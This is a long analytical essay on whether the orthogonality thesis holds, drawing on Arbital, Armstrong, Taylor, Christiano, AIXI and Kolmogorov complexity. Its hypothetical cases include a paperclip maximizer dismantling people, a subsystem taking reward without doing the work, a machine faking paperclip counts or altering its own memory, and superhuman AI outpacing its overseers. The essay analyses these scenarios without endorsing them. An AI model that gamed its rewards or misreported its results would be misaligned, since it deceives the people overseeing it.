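Arbital gives a shallow and a deep version of the argument. In the shallow version, people rank outcomes as better or worse, and a paperclip maximizer ranks them by number of paperclips. This ranking plays the same part in the machine's reasoning as "better" does in ours. Since the machine can study the facts separately from the ranking, it can know as much about metallurgy or human psychology as an agent that ranks outcomes differently.

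This makes the machine sound like someone with a rival morality, so one could ask whether a very intelligent agent would notice that our ranking is better justified than its own. One could reply that "better justified" is just another ranking, and that the machine has its own version of it. But then someone can ask which of those two rankings is better justified, which restarts the dispute.

The deep version avoids this by removing the rival morality. The machine deals only with questions such as "How many paperclips will result if I do this?" and "What could I do that would result in a lot of paperclips?" These have true or false answers. If the machine takes a person apart for raw material, it does so because it has correctly worked out that this will lead to more paperclips, and it isn't disagreeing with anyone about the value of human life. If it rewrites its own code, it asks only how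 many paperclips the new code will lead to, not whether the new code is justified. Watching the machine would therefore teach us nothing about what is right. This is why someone can accept the orthogonality thesis and also believe there are objective moral truths.

Armstrong quotes an online commenter who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. A chess computer works out which moves lead to a win, and a better one still works out only that. A participant in *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis* replied that one could equally ask how good it would have to be before it started killing people or making paperclips. The reply is fair, because a chess computer has no information about hunger. The deep version has to cover a machine that has information about everything, including what people mean by right and wrong.

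Some people would expect such a machine to change its behaviour, because they think that anyone who really understands what is right must be motivated to do it. This view contradicts the orthogonality thesis. Arbital distinguishes it from a view more common among philosophers, that part of what a speaker means by calling an action right is that the speaker is motivated to do it. A paperclip maximizer is compatible with the more common view, since it could predict every moral judgement that people make without making any itself. The deep version doesn't prove that the first view is false, but it requires anyone who holds that view to explain which question about paperclips the machine would get wrong.

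### Does Hume's argument pass the arithmetic test?

Hume's argument does better than the counting argument in some wordings but not in others. In one version, something inside a mind causes it to prefer curing cancer to making paperclips, so a mind with a different cause could have the opposite preference. This is true, but something inside a mind also causes it to believe that 2 + 2 = 4, and a mind with a different cause could believe that 2 + 2 = 5. Arbital accepts that, to a sceptic, this version supports only the ultraweak form.

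Another version of the argument is stronger. The physical world contains no "better than" relation that a mind has to represent in order to predict what matter will do. A designer can therefore change how a machine ranks actions without changing the part that makes predictions. Nobody can do the same with arithmetic, because that part uses it constantly. Some simple theoretical agent designs also accept any ranking of outcomes as an input, but no known design lets its maker choose what 2 + 2 equals and still works well.

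The comparison with arithmetic might become close again if moral truths were like mathematical truths. Two participants in *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis* argued about this. The first doubted that there are objective moral truths because he couldn't see how the world would look different without them. The second answered that mathematicians don't prove theorems by observation either. The first replied that we trust mathematics as a whole because it works so well in practice, and that no method of finding moral truths has a similar record. The second pointed out that most of mathematics doesn't describe anything physical, so its truth can't depend on that kind of success.

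The strong thesis can be true whether or not there are moral truths. A mind with false beliefs about arithmetic makes bad predictions because it uses arithmetic to make them, but a mind that ignores moral truths might still predict the price of steel accurately. A critic would have to show that ignoring moral truths makes an agent worse at predicting or planning, not just that such truths exist.

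Hume's argument has a more serious limitation on the question of efficiency. An agent with limited time needs some ranking of what is worth doing to decide which experiments to run and which questions to think about. Arbital admits that Hume's distinction isn't enough here. A comment in *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis* describes a machine that looks at every possible action and picks the one that leads to the most paperclips. This machine makes no value judgements, so it fits the deep version. But it would need an impractical amount of computing power, because it never decides that an action isn't worth examining.

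A more practical machine could rank questions by how much the answers would help it make paperclips. How much an answer would help is still a matter of fact, but the machine has to use computing power to work it out. *Emergent morality in AI weakens the Orthogonality Thesis* finds the Humean argument strong for an agent's final goal but weak for the process of pursuing that goal. This seems mistaken as an objection to the possibility thesis, because the agent can treat every choice of means as a question about consequences. It has more force against the strong thesis, because Hume's distinction doesn't show how much effort those questions take to answer.

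### Being paid to make paperclips

The paying aliens from Yudkowsky's definition of tractability also provide a more direct argument that a strange goal adds no difficulty. Suppose they credibly offer a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would estimate how many paperclips different plans would produce and look for plans that produced a lot. They would also keep harvesting crops and eating, because they would need to stay alive to make paperclips. Even if the aliens offered a galaxy's resources for each paperclip, and paperclips became everyone's top priority, people could still plan sensibly. If so, an agent that simply wanted paperclips should be able to plan equally well.

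Armstrong had used real jobs to make a similar point. People's instrumental goals vary much more than their final goals. To earn a living, they walk dogs, solve equations, enhance shareholder value or put sharks into tanks. Some have designed weapons or organised the logistics of genocide. A commenter on *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis* imagined a computer game set in a medieval fantasy world, in which players receive real money for each paperclip they collect. Within the game, the players would behave like paperclip maximizers. The designers could have chosen any other goal just as easily.

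The argument has an unstated premise, which appears here as step 3:

1. People whom aliens paid to make paperclips could find good ways of making them without any special difficulty.
2. Working out which plans produce a lot of paperclips is the same problem whatever one's reason for wanting to know.
3. A designer could replace the desire for payment with a final desire for paperclips, without making the mind worse at solving the problem and without adding anything to it except the new goal.
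4. So there could be an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake and plans as well as the people whom the aliens pay.

Steps 1 and 2 don't support step 3, because they are about people who keep their ordinary human values while making paperclips. Both steps would still be true if every mind with a final desire for paperclips were rather dull. Step 3 is also very close to the strong thesis itself, so the argument is only convincing if there is some independent reason to believe step 3.

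The best reason to accept the thesis is that skill at planning seems easy to redirect. A person who can plan a wedding can usually plan a funeral. Armstrong notes that any superintelligence must be able to predict the consequences of its possible actions and choose the best action. If only certain goals were compatible with this ability, an agent would have to lose it when its goal changed to any other, which he finds very counterintuitive.

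He also describes a trick for getting work out of a machine that doesn't share its owners' goal. Suppose a benevolent AI would spend a day making paperclips if it expected a large enough reward afterwards, perhaps something wonderful for humanity. Its owners could let it work for the day, switch it off without giving the reward, and do the same with a fresh copy the next day. They would get a full day's skilled work each time. Anyone who denies that this could work would have to believe that a program can do a day's work only if nobody switches it off afterwards.

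This is a clever argument for possibility, and it also suggests the work could be efficient. But the program makes paperclips only because it loves humanity and believes in the reward. It hasn't acquired a final desire for paperclips, so the example doesn't confirm step 3.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that Armstrong argues only against an overly strong claim. The post quotes his list of what anyone who denies the thesis has to believe, including that no such trick would ever work. But someone who doubts Yudkowsky's strong form could accept that all of Armstrong's tricks would work and still think that each makes the agent harder to build or run.

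### Jobs that people refuse

The commenter who proposed the paperclip game later found a problem with it. He thought that no amount of money would get normal players to torture characters realistic enough to count as people. Others disagreed, pointing out that torture used to be popular entertainment. One said he would torture a stranger for a billion dollars if he could get away with it, then lowered his price to a hundred million.

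If people do refuse, we can't use them to find out how well a mind could pursue the goal. But they would refuse because of their other values, which an agent with the terrible goal as its only final goal wouldn't have. The refusal therefore doesn't suggest that the goal makes planning harder. To avoid the refusal, Armstrong imagines a powerful and truthful being that asks people only to design a program with the goal and promises that nobody will ever run it. They could then work on the design with a clear conscience.

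In this respect, an agent that wants the outcome for its own sake may do better than one who works for pay. Employees get bored, have scruples and go home to their families. A single-minded agent would not have these distractions, which makes it easier to believe that it could match an employee, provided that it doesn't also lack something useful.

### Curiosity and other useful motives

An agent that wanted only to make paperclips might lack the curiosity of people who make them for money. Those people still enjoy understanding things, and they may discover a better alloy because they find metals interesting. They also learn from their colleagues, partly because they like company and want respect. In *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis*, a commenter called torekp argued that intelligence depends on motives such as curiosity, truth-seeking and a liking for simple and elegant explanations,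 and that the thesis would become a tautology if its defenders decided not to count these as motives.

Torekp thought that an intelligent agent could combine these motives with almost any other goal. On this view, a machine could be curious and also want paperclips, but a machine that wanted only paperclips would be less intelligent than it could be. That would contradict the strong thesis, which covers agents with only one final goal.

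Arbital answers a version of this objection, in which a paperclip maximizer neglects electromagnetism because it is interested only in paperclips. People who make this objection believe that studying electromagnetism would lead to more paperclips. If they are right, a sufficiently intelligent paperclip maximizer would know this too, and would study electromagnetism for that reason. Likewise, the machine can be friendly to colleagues for as long as that helps it make paperclips.

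This is a good reply if the agent can tell in advance what will turn out to be useful. A curious person doesn't have to make that calculation, and often learns things whose use nobody could have foreseen. The machine could respond by adopting a policy of exploring whatever looks interesting, because such policies tend to be useful. It would then behave like a curious agent while wanting only paperclips. But it would have to work out that the policy was worthwhile, and keep checking that it still was. How much extra work this takes depends on how easily an agent can handle long chains of subgoals. The payment argument can't answer that question, because the people in it are already curious.

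A defender could try to keep these useful motives by leaving the paid worker's mind as it is and putting the payer inside the machine. Armstrong suggests something like this in a gentler variant of his threatened program, where a "corporation" part rewards an "employee" part through an internal channel. If this worked, the system would need little more than a worker's mind, a way of measuring progress and a reward channel. For any goal that is easy to measure, this would limit how much difficulty the goal could add to building or running the agent.

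But an intelligent employee might find a way to take the reward without making any paperclips. Armstrong assumes the internal money would align the two parts perfectly, which seems too optimistic when the employee is much cleverer than the part that checks its work. Elsewhere he accepts that overseers of roughly human intelligence couldn't control a "fantastically superhuman" AI. Like the threatened program, the arrangement is twisted, since most of the machine's intelligence belongs to a part that doesn't care about paperclips. Armstrong says an employee with a humanlike mind would soon share the corporation's goals, as some hostages come to sympathise with their captors. The corporation part would then be unnecessary. But this assumes the employee could acquire the new goal without any loss, which is what step 3 was supposed to establish.

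### Who counts the paperclips?

The aliens also decide what counts as a paperclip, and they presumably refuse to pay for fakes. A worker who wonders whether a microscopic paperclip counts can ask them, but an agent with nobody to ask would need its own answer. A commenter on Arbital wondered whether a paperclip maximizer would take liberties with the definition once it learned that static electricity can hold papers together.

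But the agent could carry a copy of the aliens' rule. The rule would be part of the statement of U, which the strong thesis doesn't count as an extra difficulty. This works well if the rule is short and covers every case, but less well if the aliens use their own judgement in hard cases, because the agent would then have to contain a model of that judgement or some substitute for it. Even so, the difficulty would come from the vagueness of "paperclip", and an agent with a vague benevolent goal would have the same problem, probably a worse one. It is harder to say what happens to the goal when the agent's whole picture of the physical world changes, which depends on whether goals can be separated from concepts.

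Another problem is that a machine might fake its results. Dmytry, a commenter on *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis*, suggested that it might put one paperclip in a box of mirrors and announce that it had made infinitely many. It might also alter its own memory to raise its paperclip count. Aliens who inspected the goods would catch a worker who tried this, but nobody inspects the goods when a machine works for itself.

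Vladimir Nesov replied that a machine's model of the world can represent the paperclips separately from the machine's own count of them. If its goal refers to the paperclips, altering the count achieves nothing, and a machine that plans with this model will recognize that. His reply shows that a machine built carefully enough need not deceive itself. Dmytry thought that making a goal refer to the outside world in this way would take an immense amount of work by hand. If he is right, the payment argument leaves out this work, since people already know the difference between having a paperclip and thinking they have one. But a machine that wanted people to be happy would need the same ability, so the difficulty isn't specific to paperclips. Goals that concern only the machine's own internal signals would be easier to build because they don't require this ability.

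### A strange belief in place of a strange value

Jessica Taylor, who used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and rejects the strong thesis, broadly accepts the payment argument but points out that it replaces a strange value with a strange belief. Readers find it hard to imagine wanting paperclips for their own sake, so Yudkowsky asks them to imagine believing that making paperclips will bring them things they already want.

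A defender can reply that this is what makes it a good argument. A planner chooses actions by combining its beliefs and values, and a strange belief can lead to the same choices as a strange value. On this view, if the strange belief doesn't make planning harder, the strange value shouldn't either.

The payment argument faces a difficulty because intelligent agents revise their beliefs. People would keep asking whether the aliens were honest, whether they could afford a galaxy per paperclip and which kinds of paperclip they preferred. As the people became more intelligent, their answers might change, and so might their plans. A final desire for paperclips, however, is supposed to stay the same no matter how intelligent the agent becomes. The thought experiment avoids this problem by making the offer credible. If the aliens always pay promptly, people have good evidence that they will be paid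 and no reason to stop believing it.

But that evidence disappears if someone builds the machine in a world without aliens. A designer could take a benevolent mind and add the false belief that someone will pay for paperclips. The program would be only slightly longer, but an intelligent machine would eventually notice that no payment had arrived. To keep the machine working, the designer would have to stop it from noticing, and under the strong thesis it shouldn't need such a blind spot. A final desire for paperclips wouldn't require the machine to believe anything false. So the defender of the thesis needs a machine that values paperclips for their own sake, even though the thought experiment only shows one that believes it will be paid for them.

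The payments can also make the comparison unfair, because someone who earns a million dollars per paperclip can spend the money on more factories, while an agent that makes paperclips for their own sake gets only the paperclips. Taylor suggests imagining that the payment comes in the far future, perhaps even in another universe. This removes the advantage and makes the belief in payment more like a final value, because nothing rewards the agent along the way. It also makes the belief much harder to check. Taylor argues more generally that one can often change an agent's beliefs and offset this by changing its values, so that it still acts the same way, and uses this to question whether beliefs and values are really separate.

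### Costs that the payment argument leaves open

The argument is strongest when applied to the effort of ordinary planning. If two equally intelligent agents both want to know where to build a paperclip factory, it is hard to see why the question would be harder for one just because it has a different reason for asking. But people who work for pay plan with human curiosity, habits and social instincts, so the thought experiment doesn't show how much computing an agent would need if it had to justify everything it did by counting paperclips. Christiano, commenting on Arbital, thought the only robust argument for the thesis was that agents with unlimited computing power could probably have any goal. He pointed out that this "doesn't speak to efficiency".

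The aliens' offer doesn't show, however, how long the program would be for a mind with a desire for paperclips in place of human values. The offer adds only a few sentences of information to a person, who is already a complete mind with human values. Replacing those values might make the program shorter, or much of what makes people intelligent might depend on what they care about.

The argument from payment is even weaker as evidence about the effects of reflection. Paid workers can think about their job as hard as they like without finding it pointless, because each paperclip brings them something they value. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake has no further reason to make them, so the paid workers' example can't show whether it would keep its goal after noticing this.

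## Description length: does a strange goal make the agent's program longer?

If the shortest possible program for a highly intelligent paperclip maximizer is longer than the one for an equally intelligent benevolent machine, and not just because paperclips take longer to define, then the strong thesis is false. The payment argument can't settle whether it is longer, because the aliens make their offer to people who already have complete minds. Algorithmic information theory, the mathematics of program length, is more useful here.

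### Program length and the simplicity prior

*Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) defines the Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x as roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then halts. A string of ten thousand ones has a small K because a short loop can print it. The digits of pi look random, but a short program can keep producing them forever. The shortest program that prints the results of ten thousand coin tosses is almost certainly about as long as the list of results itself. A random ordering of a million numbered stones takes about 18.5 million bits to specify.

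The definition also covers functions, so K(U) is the length of the shortest program that calculates U. Let K(agent) be the length of the shortest program that pursues U with some given level of skill. K does not depend on running time.

Nobody can compute K in general. K is at most the length of any working program, but there is usually no way to tell whether a shorter one exists. This helps the defender of the strong thesis, who only has to describe one program that is short enough, whereas a critic who thinks that every paperclip maximizer is too long has to rule out all programs up to that length.

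Program length can also be turned into a probability. If someone picks a program by tossing a coin for each bit, a particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2^−n. Each extra bit halves the probability, so a program that is ten bits longer is 1,024 times less likely. Similarly, a simplicity prior gives each possibility x a weight of 2^−K(x) before any evidence. The prior doesn't forecast what people will build, since engineers don't choose programs at random.

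### An upper bound on the agent's length

Jessica Taylor takes the strong thesis to imply an approximate equation about length:

K(agent) ≈ K(intelligence) + K(goal) + constant

This combines two claims, that the agent's program is no longer than the sum and that it is no shorter. The first is the absolute reading's claim about length. The comparative reading needs both, since a goal would have an advantage if its agent's program were shorter than the sum.

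The first claim follows from a simple construction, if there is a program M that plans well for any utility function it receives as input. To build an agent that pursues U, a programmer can write out M, then the shortest program for U, then a short instruction to run M with U as its goal. So

K(agent) ≤ K(M) + K(U) + c

where c is the length of the instruction. There may be a shorter agent with the same goal and skill, but the shortest one can't be longer than this.

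The instruction is the same for every goal. Suppose M takes 1,000,000 bits, a definition of paperclips takes 5,000 and the instruction takes 50. Then some paperclip maximizer needs at most 1,005,050 bits. That program is too short to contain ten million lines of code that turn kind impulses into plans for making paperclips, and M has no kind impulses to redirect.

The payment argument had to assume that a designer could replace one final goal with another without adding anything else. With M, the designer only has to change the input, so the argument now depends on whether M exists.

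The length of M also matters. A mind with one goal built into every part of it might not need some of the code that a general planner needs. If this saved 30,000 bits, a paperclip maximizer built from M could be 30,000 bits longer than the specialised mind, even after allowing for the lengths of their goals. But this excess would have the same upper limit for every goal, however strange, because M is one fixed program. If "intelligence in general" means the ability to plan for any goal, it is more natural to regard the specialised mind as unusually short than to regard all the others as too long.

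### AIXI as a planner for any goal

With unlimited computing power, AIXI comes close to being M. It considers every computable hypothesis about how its surroundings respond to its actions, and weights each one by the simplicity prior. It updates the weights as it makes observations, and chooses the policy with the highest expected reward.

In the original model, the reward is a signal that AIXI receives from outside. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, replace the total reward with a utility function that scores the agent's whole history of actions and observations. At the start, before any observations, the score of a policy is

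Σ 2^−K(h) × E[U | h, policy]

where the sum covers every hypothesis h. U appears in only one place, and the weights don't depend on it.

Suppose two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, with complexities of 10 and 12 bits, so the first has four times the weight of the second. Plan A would yield 100 paperclips under the first hypothesis and none under the second. Plan B would yield 50 under the first and 300 under the second. The weighted averages are 80 for A and 100 for B, so a paperclip maximizer chooses B. An agent that wanted as few paperclips as possible would choose A, using the same hypotheses and weights.

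The choice of U is almost unrestricted. Wyeth and Hutter prove that a best policy exists as long as U is continuous, which roughly means that a long enough beginning of the history determines the final score to any desired precision. The total number of paperclips over an endless future is not continuous, because after any beginning the total can still grow without limit. A paperclip count would be continuous if it were capped each year and gave each year half the weight of the year before.

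Wyeth and Hutter also describe a goal with no best policy. An agent that first takes a certain action at step t scores 1 − 1/t. Waiting until step 10 earns 0.9 and waiting until step 100 earns 0.99, so waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. An agent can still get as close to 1 as it likes by waiting long enough. The problem comes from how the goal treats an endless future, and a goal about happiness could have the same problem.

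AIXI doesn't need a separate desire for knowledge either. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that actions likely to reduce AIXI's uncertainty help it earn more reward in the long run, so it already has a reason to explore. Curiosity therefore doesn't require extra code, at least for an agent with unlimited computing power.

No computer can run AIXI, so it has no program whose length we could measure. AIXI-tl, the version with limits on time and program length, does have a program, which can be short because it mostly consists of instructions for searching through other programs. Even an enormous limit such as 10^100 is easy to write down. Armstrong notes that AIXI-tl works with any reward signal it is given, but it is far too slow to use and is limited to goals about its sensory data.

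Wyeth and Hutter allow many more goals, but these are still functions of the agent's actions and observations. According to Arbital, there are formulas for agents that can optimise any given goal, provided the agent is larger than its environment. An agent could do this by applying U to its hypotheses about the world instead of its observations. U would then have to recognise paperclips in every hypothesis, whatever terms the hypothesis used, which might make U much longer. But the extra length would come from stating the goal, and the same would be true of a goal about happiness.

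So the absolute reading looks right about program length when computing power is unlimited. But a planner that has to work quickly would probably need a much longer program, full of shortcuts, and nobody has shown that one set of shortcuts would serve every goal equally well.

### What the constant can hide

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Grünwald and Vitányi show that for any two general-purpose languages there is a constant C such that no string's K differs by more than C between them. For example, someone can write a translator from Java to Lisp, so the shortest Lisp program for a string is never longer than the shortest Java program plus the translator. But the translator might be very long, so Grünwald and Vitányi don't consider it very meaningful to say that a particular string has a complexity of exactly b bits.

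A claim that ends with "plus a constant" can be trivially true for a finite list of goals, because some constant is always large enough to cover the extra bits each goal needs. If paperclip maximizers all needed a million extra bits, someone could call those million bits the constant. The upper bound avoids this problem because c is the length of a particular instruction, which a programmer could write out and measure, and because the same c covers infinitely many goals.

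The choice of language, or "reference machine", can also reverse a comparison between two goals. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) contrasts "natural" machines, on which a string of zeros is simpler than a string that starts with zeros and then changes to ones, with "gruesome" machines, on which the reverse is true. One could also invent a language in which the single character 0 means "maximise human welfare" and the definition of a paperclip takes a billion bits. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) deal with this by considering only "reasonable" languages, in which certain basic operations have short programs. They admit that defining a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem.

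When we compare the lengths of two goals, no data comes in to correct for the choice of machine. So it doesn't help to reply, as people who use the simplicity prior for prediction often do, that the choice matters less and less as data comes in.

The reference machine also affects how well AIXI plans. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) gives two examples of simplicity priors that make AIXI misbehave drastically. It also shows that AIXI can score close to the minimum possible intelligence if one measures intelligence with a different prior. More data may not help, because AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but not necessarily of others. If its prior strongly predicts that a harmless action would be disastrous, AIXI may never try the action and so never correct the error. The fault lies in the prior, and a benevolent AIXI could have the same prior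 as easily as a paperclip maximizer could.

### Goals that reuse the agent's own machinery

Taylor disputes the claim that the agent's program is never shorter than the sum. She expects a mind's structure and its values to share information, because values that reuse parts of the mind take fewer bits to state. Her example is a mind that creates abstract algebraic structures and looks for analogies between them and the world. Its program could state a goal about such structures briefly, because it already contains the definitions.

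The overlap between two objects has an exact measure, called mutual information:

I(M : U) = K(M) + K(U) − K(M, U)

Here K(M, U) is the length of the shortest program that produces both M and U. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains mutual information as the number of bits that two objects can share when someone describes them together. Rearranging gives

K(M, U) = K(M) + K(U) − I(M : U)

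Apart from a constant, the mutual information between M and U can't be negative. If M and U have nothing in common, the total description length is the sum of their separate lengths. If they overlap, a programmer can describe the common part once and save some bits. Shared structure can therefore shorten the program for some goals, but it can't push the total above the sum for any goal.

Under the simplicity prior, a slightly shorter program can be much more likely. Suppose M takes 1,000,000 bits and two goals take 500 bits each to state on their own. One goal can use a routine that M already contains, so it adds only 480 bits, while the other adds the full 500. The 20-bit difference is about 0.002% of the program, but it makes the agent with the shorter program 2^20 times as likely under the prior, or a little over a million times.

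Whether the extra length matters depends on how the agent is produced. An engineer who wanted the second goal wouldn't care about 20 extra bits, but a process that sampled programs from the prior would almost never produce that goal rather than the first. How closely neural network training resembles such a process is an empirical question.

Taylor concludes that the strong thesis is false because some combinations of intelligence and values are more natural than others. This is a good argument against the comparative reading, but it doesn't refute the absolute reading, because the agent without the discount still needs only M plus a statement of its goal and the short instruction.

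A defender of the comparative reading might measure the goal's length differently. Grünwald and Vitányi give a rule that K(M, U) equals, up to a constant, K(M) plus the number of bits needed to specify U given the shortest program for M. If K(goal) means that number of bits, the discounts disappear and Taylor's equation holds for every goal. But the rule applies to any two objects, so we would then learn nothing about minds in particular from the equation. The comparative reading is only interesting if the goal has a length that doesn't depend on which agent pursues it.

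Goals about the agent's own thinking are the clearest cases where a goal can reuse code the agent already needs. Wyeth and Hutter mention Laurent Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents, which explore because they intrinsically desire surprise. An observation is surprising if the agent considered it improbable, and AIXI has to compute such probabilities anyway, so this U adds very little to the program. Some goals about the outside world should also need less new code, which matters because a defender could say that the thesis doesn't cover goals about the agent's own mind. For example, a planner that moves objects around probably needs some way of representing distance, so the goal of spreading objects far apart would take less code to add.

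Sensible goals aren't always the ones that an agent's existing code makes shorter to specify. A mind developed from the control system of a paperclip factory might already contain a good way of recognising paperclips, which a goal about paperclips could reuse.

### Which goals are short?

Under the strong thesis, the length of a goal's statement doesn't count as an added difficulty. Under the simplicity prior, however, each additional bit makes a goal less probable. Short goals, such as calculating pi, often have no moral content. Defining paperclips takes more bits, and defining human values seems to take many more still.

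Armstrong and Mindermann cite several writers, including Yudkowsky and Bostrom, who have argued that human values are complex. They begin their own argument by dividing a person into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's mistakes. To find the reward function, one has to decide which actions were mistakes and how bad they were.

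This takes a lot of information. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what these people wanted would have to include how much the bias changed each price they offered, and the same for every other bias and situation. Such judgments seem easy to most people, but Armstrong and Mindermann compare them to social skills, which also seem simple until someone tries to write them as an algorithm.

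If human values took 1,000,000 bits to state and the goal of making paperclips took 5,000, the simplicity prior would favour the paperclip maximizer by a factor of 2^995,000. These numbers are invented, but any large gap in length gives a very large factor. So if long programs are a handicap, benevolent machines are more likely to have it than paperclip maximizers.

Paul Christiano, commenting on Arbital, describes how a complex goal could also make an agent less efficient. He imagines a system that uses only 0.0000001% of its storage or internal communication for the content of its goal. On average, any part of it smaller than a billion bits would contain less than one bit of information about the goal, so the goal could hardly affect what that part does. Christiano thinks systems with more complex goals might therefore have to do at least slightly more work. This would be extra work even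 if the program were no longer than the upper bound allows. The argument is speculative, and he offers it only as one way the thesis might fail.

Human values fit inside human heads, which limits their description length, so they aren't among the cripplingly complex goals that Armstrong excludes.

### Pointing to human values

An agent's program may not need to state its goal in full. Christiano's example is an agent that wants whatever someone has written in a particular envelope. The text inside might be very long, but the instruction to follow it is short. Similarly, an agent that already had a detailed model of people might need only a short pointer to the part that represents what they value. The agent would learn the details by observing people, so those details wouldn't make its original program longer.

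The same method works for paperclips, since an agent could be told to make "the things that those people call paperclips". Most of the difference in length between the two goals might then disappear. But Christiano points out that even a simple pointer might be longer than the simplest goals, which can be stated directly, so an agent that uses a pointer could still be less efficient.

Armstrong and Mindermann give a reason to doubt that a pointer to human values could be very short. They imagine an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation and wants to work out the person's reward function. Many combinations of planner and reward function would produce the same behaviour, and some of the simplest are useless:

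- The person wants nothing and would behave this way whatever he wanted.
- The person always wants to do exactly what he does.
- The person always wants to avoid doing what he does, but is perfectly bad at getting what he wants.

A short program can construct any of these from a description of the person's behaviour. So a pointer to "the simplest explanation of what these people do" might well pick out one of them instead of what people value.

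To avoid this, the pointer needs extra information about which actions count as mistakes. Human judgements about this differ between cultures, and people can describe their own values differently when the questions are reordered, so the pointer would have to specify whose judgement to use and under what conditions. A choice between a thousand options takes only about ten bits, so a few such choices would add little, but ten thousand independent yes-or-no choices would add ten thousand bits.

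Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the pointer must be long, but they don't prove it, and they hope that a machine could infer human preferences from data with some minimal assumptions. Their observer knows only how people behave, and a mind that also knew how people's brains produce that behaviour might have better grounds for choosing between the explanations. A pointer to human values could probably be much shorter than a full statement of them, but it would probably be longer than a pointer to paperclips, because people agree much more about what a paperclip is than about what they really want.

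### Reversing a goal

However long human values are, their exact opposite is about the same length. Given a program that calculates U, a programmer can get −U by adding one step that puts a minus sign in front of the answer:

K(−U) ≤ K(U) + c′

Negating −U gives U, so the bound works in both directions. A machine that tries to make people's lives as bad as possible therefore needs a program only slightly longer or shorter than one that tries to make them as good as possible. If the difference were five bits, the longer program would be 32 times less likely under the simplicity prior, a tiny factor compared with the 2^995,000 in the earlier example. Anyone who argues that a good goal is likely because it is simple has to accept that its opposite is nearly as likely.

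Reversal also causes trouble for anyone trying to learn human values from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a person who wants R and plans normally behaves exactly like someone who wants −R and always plans as if he wanted the opposite. The two explanations have about the same complexity, so an observer can't identify the correct one by preferring simpler explanations. A machine that relied on this preference might learn the reverse of human values.

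A minus sign can change an agent's behavior in ways that have little to do with the length of its program. Some of AIXI's hypotheses eventually stop making predictions, which one can interpret as a chance that the agent dies. An agent with only positive rewards would lose its future rewards by dying. If those rewards were negative instead, dying would spare it future losses, so it might try to die. Wyeth and Hutter's utility functions can also score histories that end early, so a designer could prevent this by specifying how bad it is for the history to end, which would make U slightly longer.

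## Computing cost: does a limited agent lose efficiency by serving an arbitrary goal?

A short program can still be too slow to use. The formulas that most clearly allow any goal describe agents larger than their environments, which nobody could run, so we can't tell from them whether a machine with limited computing power would think less efficiently with some goals than with others.

### Why unlimited computing power proves so little

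Suppose an agent has to choose a plan of 50 steps, with ten options at each step, so there are 10^50 possible plans. An agent with unlimited computing power can predict the result of every plan, score each result with U and take the best. This procedure works the same way for every goal.

A real agent might have time to examine only a few billion plans, so it has to guess which ones are worth examining, and good guesses depend on the goal. An agent that wants paperclips should think about steel mills early, while one that wants to cure malaria probably shouldn't. A proof about the unlimited agent doesn't cover these guesses because that agent never has to make any.

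In the comments on Arbital, Christiano asked whether an "arbitrarily powerful" agent could be "an arbitrarily dumb search given arbitrarily large amounts of computing power". He thought the thesis made more sense, and mattered more for forecasting, if it also required high efficiency. But on that reading he considered Yudkowsky's 99% confidence "clearly crazy".

Arbital's article replies that we know of no reason why a practical machine could be built to pursue worthwhile happiness but not to maximize paperclips. It points to research on agents that can examine and rewrite themselves. As of early 2017, the latest designs for such agents needed computing time that grew roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the statements they reasoned about. If a statement of size n takes 2^(2^n) steps, one of size 5 takes about four billion steps, and for size 10 the number of steps has 309 digits.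 All these designs leave the choice of utility function open. Someone who thinks every AI will end up valuing sapient life therefore has to claim that researchers can make such designs fast for that goal but not for paperclips.

This is a fair challenge to anyone who believes only kind machines can be efficient. It is weaker against a critic who claims only that some goals slow an agent by a few per cent, or even by a factor of a thousand, because designs this slow can't reveal such a difference.

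### Wanting resources for their own sake

Nearly every agent needs resources. One objection to the strong thesis is that an agent that wants resources for their own sake will always be much better at getting them than one that wants them only to make paperclips. If so, the agents that succeed in the real world will be those that want resources as a final goal.

Yudkowsky replies to this in Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals*. He imagines a paperclip maximizer that breaks its goal into smaller and smaller subgoals. In simplified form, with only one subgoal at each level, part of the chain looks like this:

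- make paperclips
- get matter under its control
- explore the universe to find matter
- build interstellar probes
- gather all the materials for a probe in one place
- lay the next 20 sets of rails for the cart that carries the titanium
- move the left controller upward.

The last item is the 25th subgoal, and the list leaves out many in between. The agent must pursue each subgoal without undermining any goal higher up. For example, using all the available iron as armour for guard ships would bring the iron under the machine's control but leave none for paperclips. The machine therefore looks for ways to get matter that still let it make paperclips.

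An agent that wanted only to hoard resources would have nearly the same chain, without the top item. It would still have to design probes, gather titanium and lay rails, and make each step fit with the ones above it. Using up most of its fuel to fetch a small asteroid, for instance, would leave it with fewer resources. Yudkowsky argues that any competent agent has to coordinate its subgoals like this all the time. Otherwise it couldn't win a game of Go, build a factory or even walk across a room. If an agent can already manage 25 levels, adding one more at the top shouldn't make it much slower.

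A paperclip maximizer also doesn't have to think about paperclips every time it moves a controller. An efficient planner can usually work out how to lay rails without considering what the cart is for. It has to check its higher goals only when a choice might have distant consequences. For example, it could get rails laid by building an independent superintelligence that wants only to lay rails, but that would be a disaster for almost any other goal. Yudkowsky expects the great majority of choices not to need such checks.

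The extra computing depends on how often the agent must check a choice against its final goal and how much computing each check takes. Suppose one choice in a thousand needs a check, and each check takes ten times as much computing as an ordinary choice. The checks then add 1% to the total. A hoarder must make similar checks against its own goal, so its advantage is only the difference between the computing the two agents spend on checks. But if a goal were so delicate that every second choice needed a check, the checks would slow the agent down a lot.

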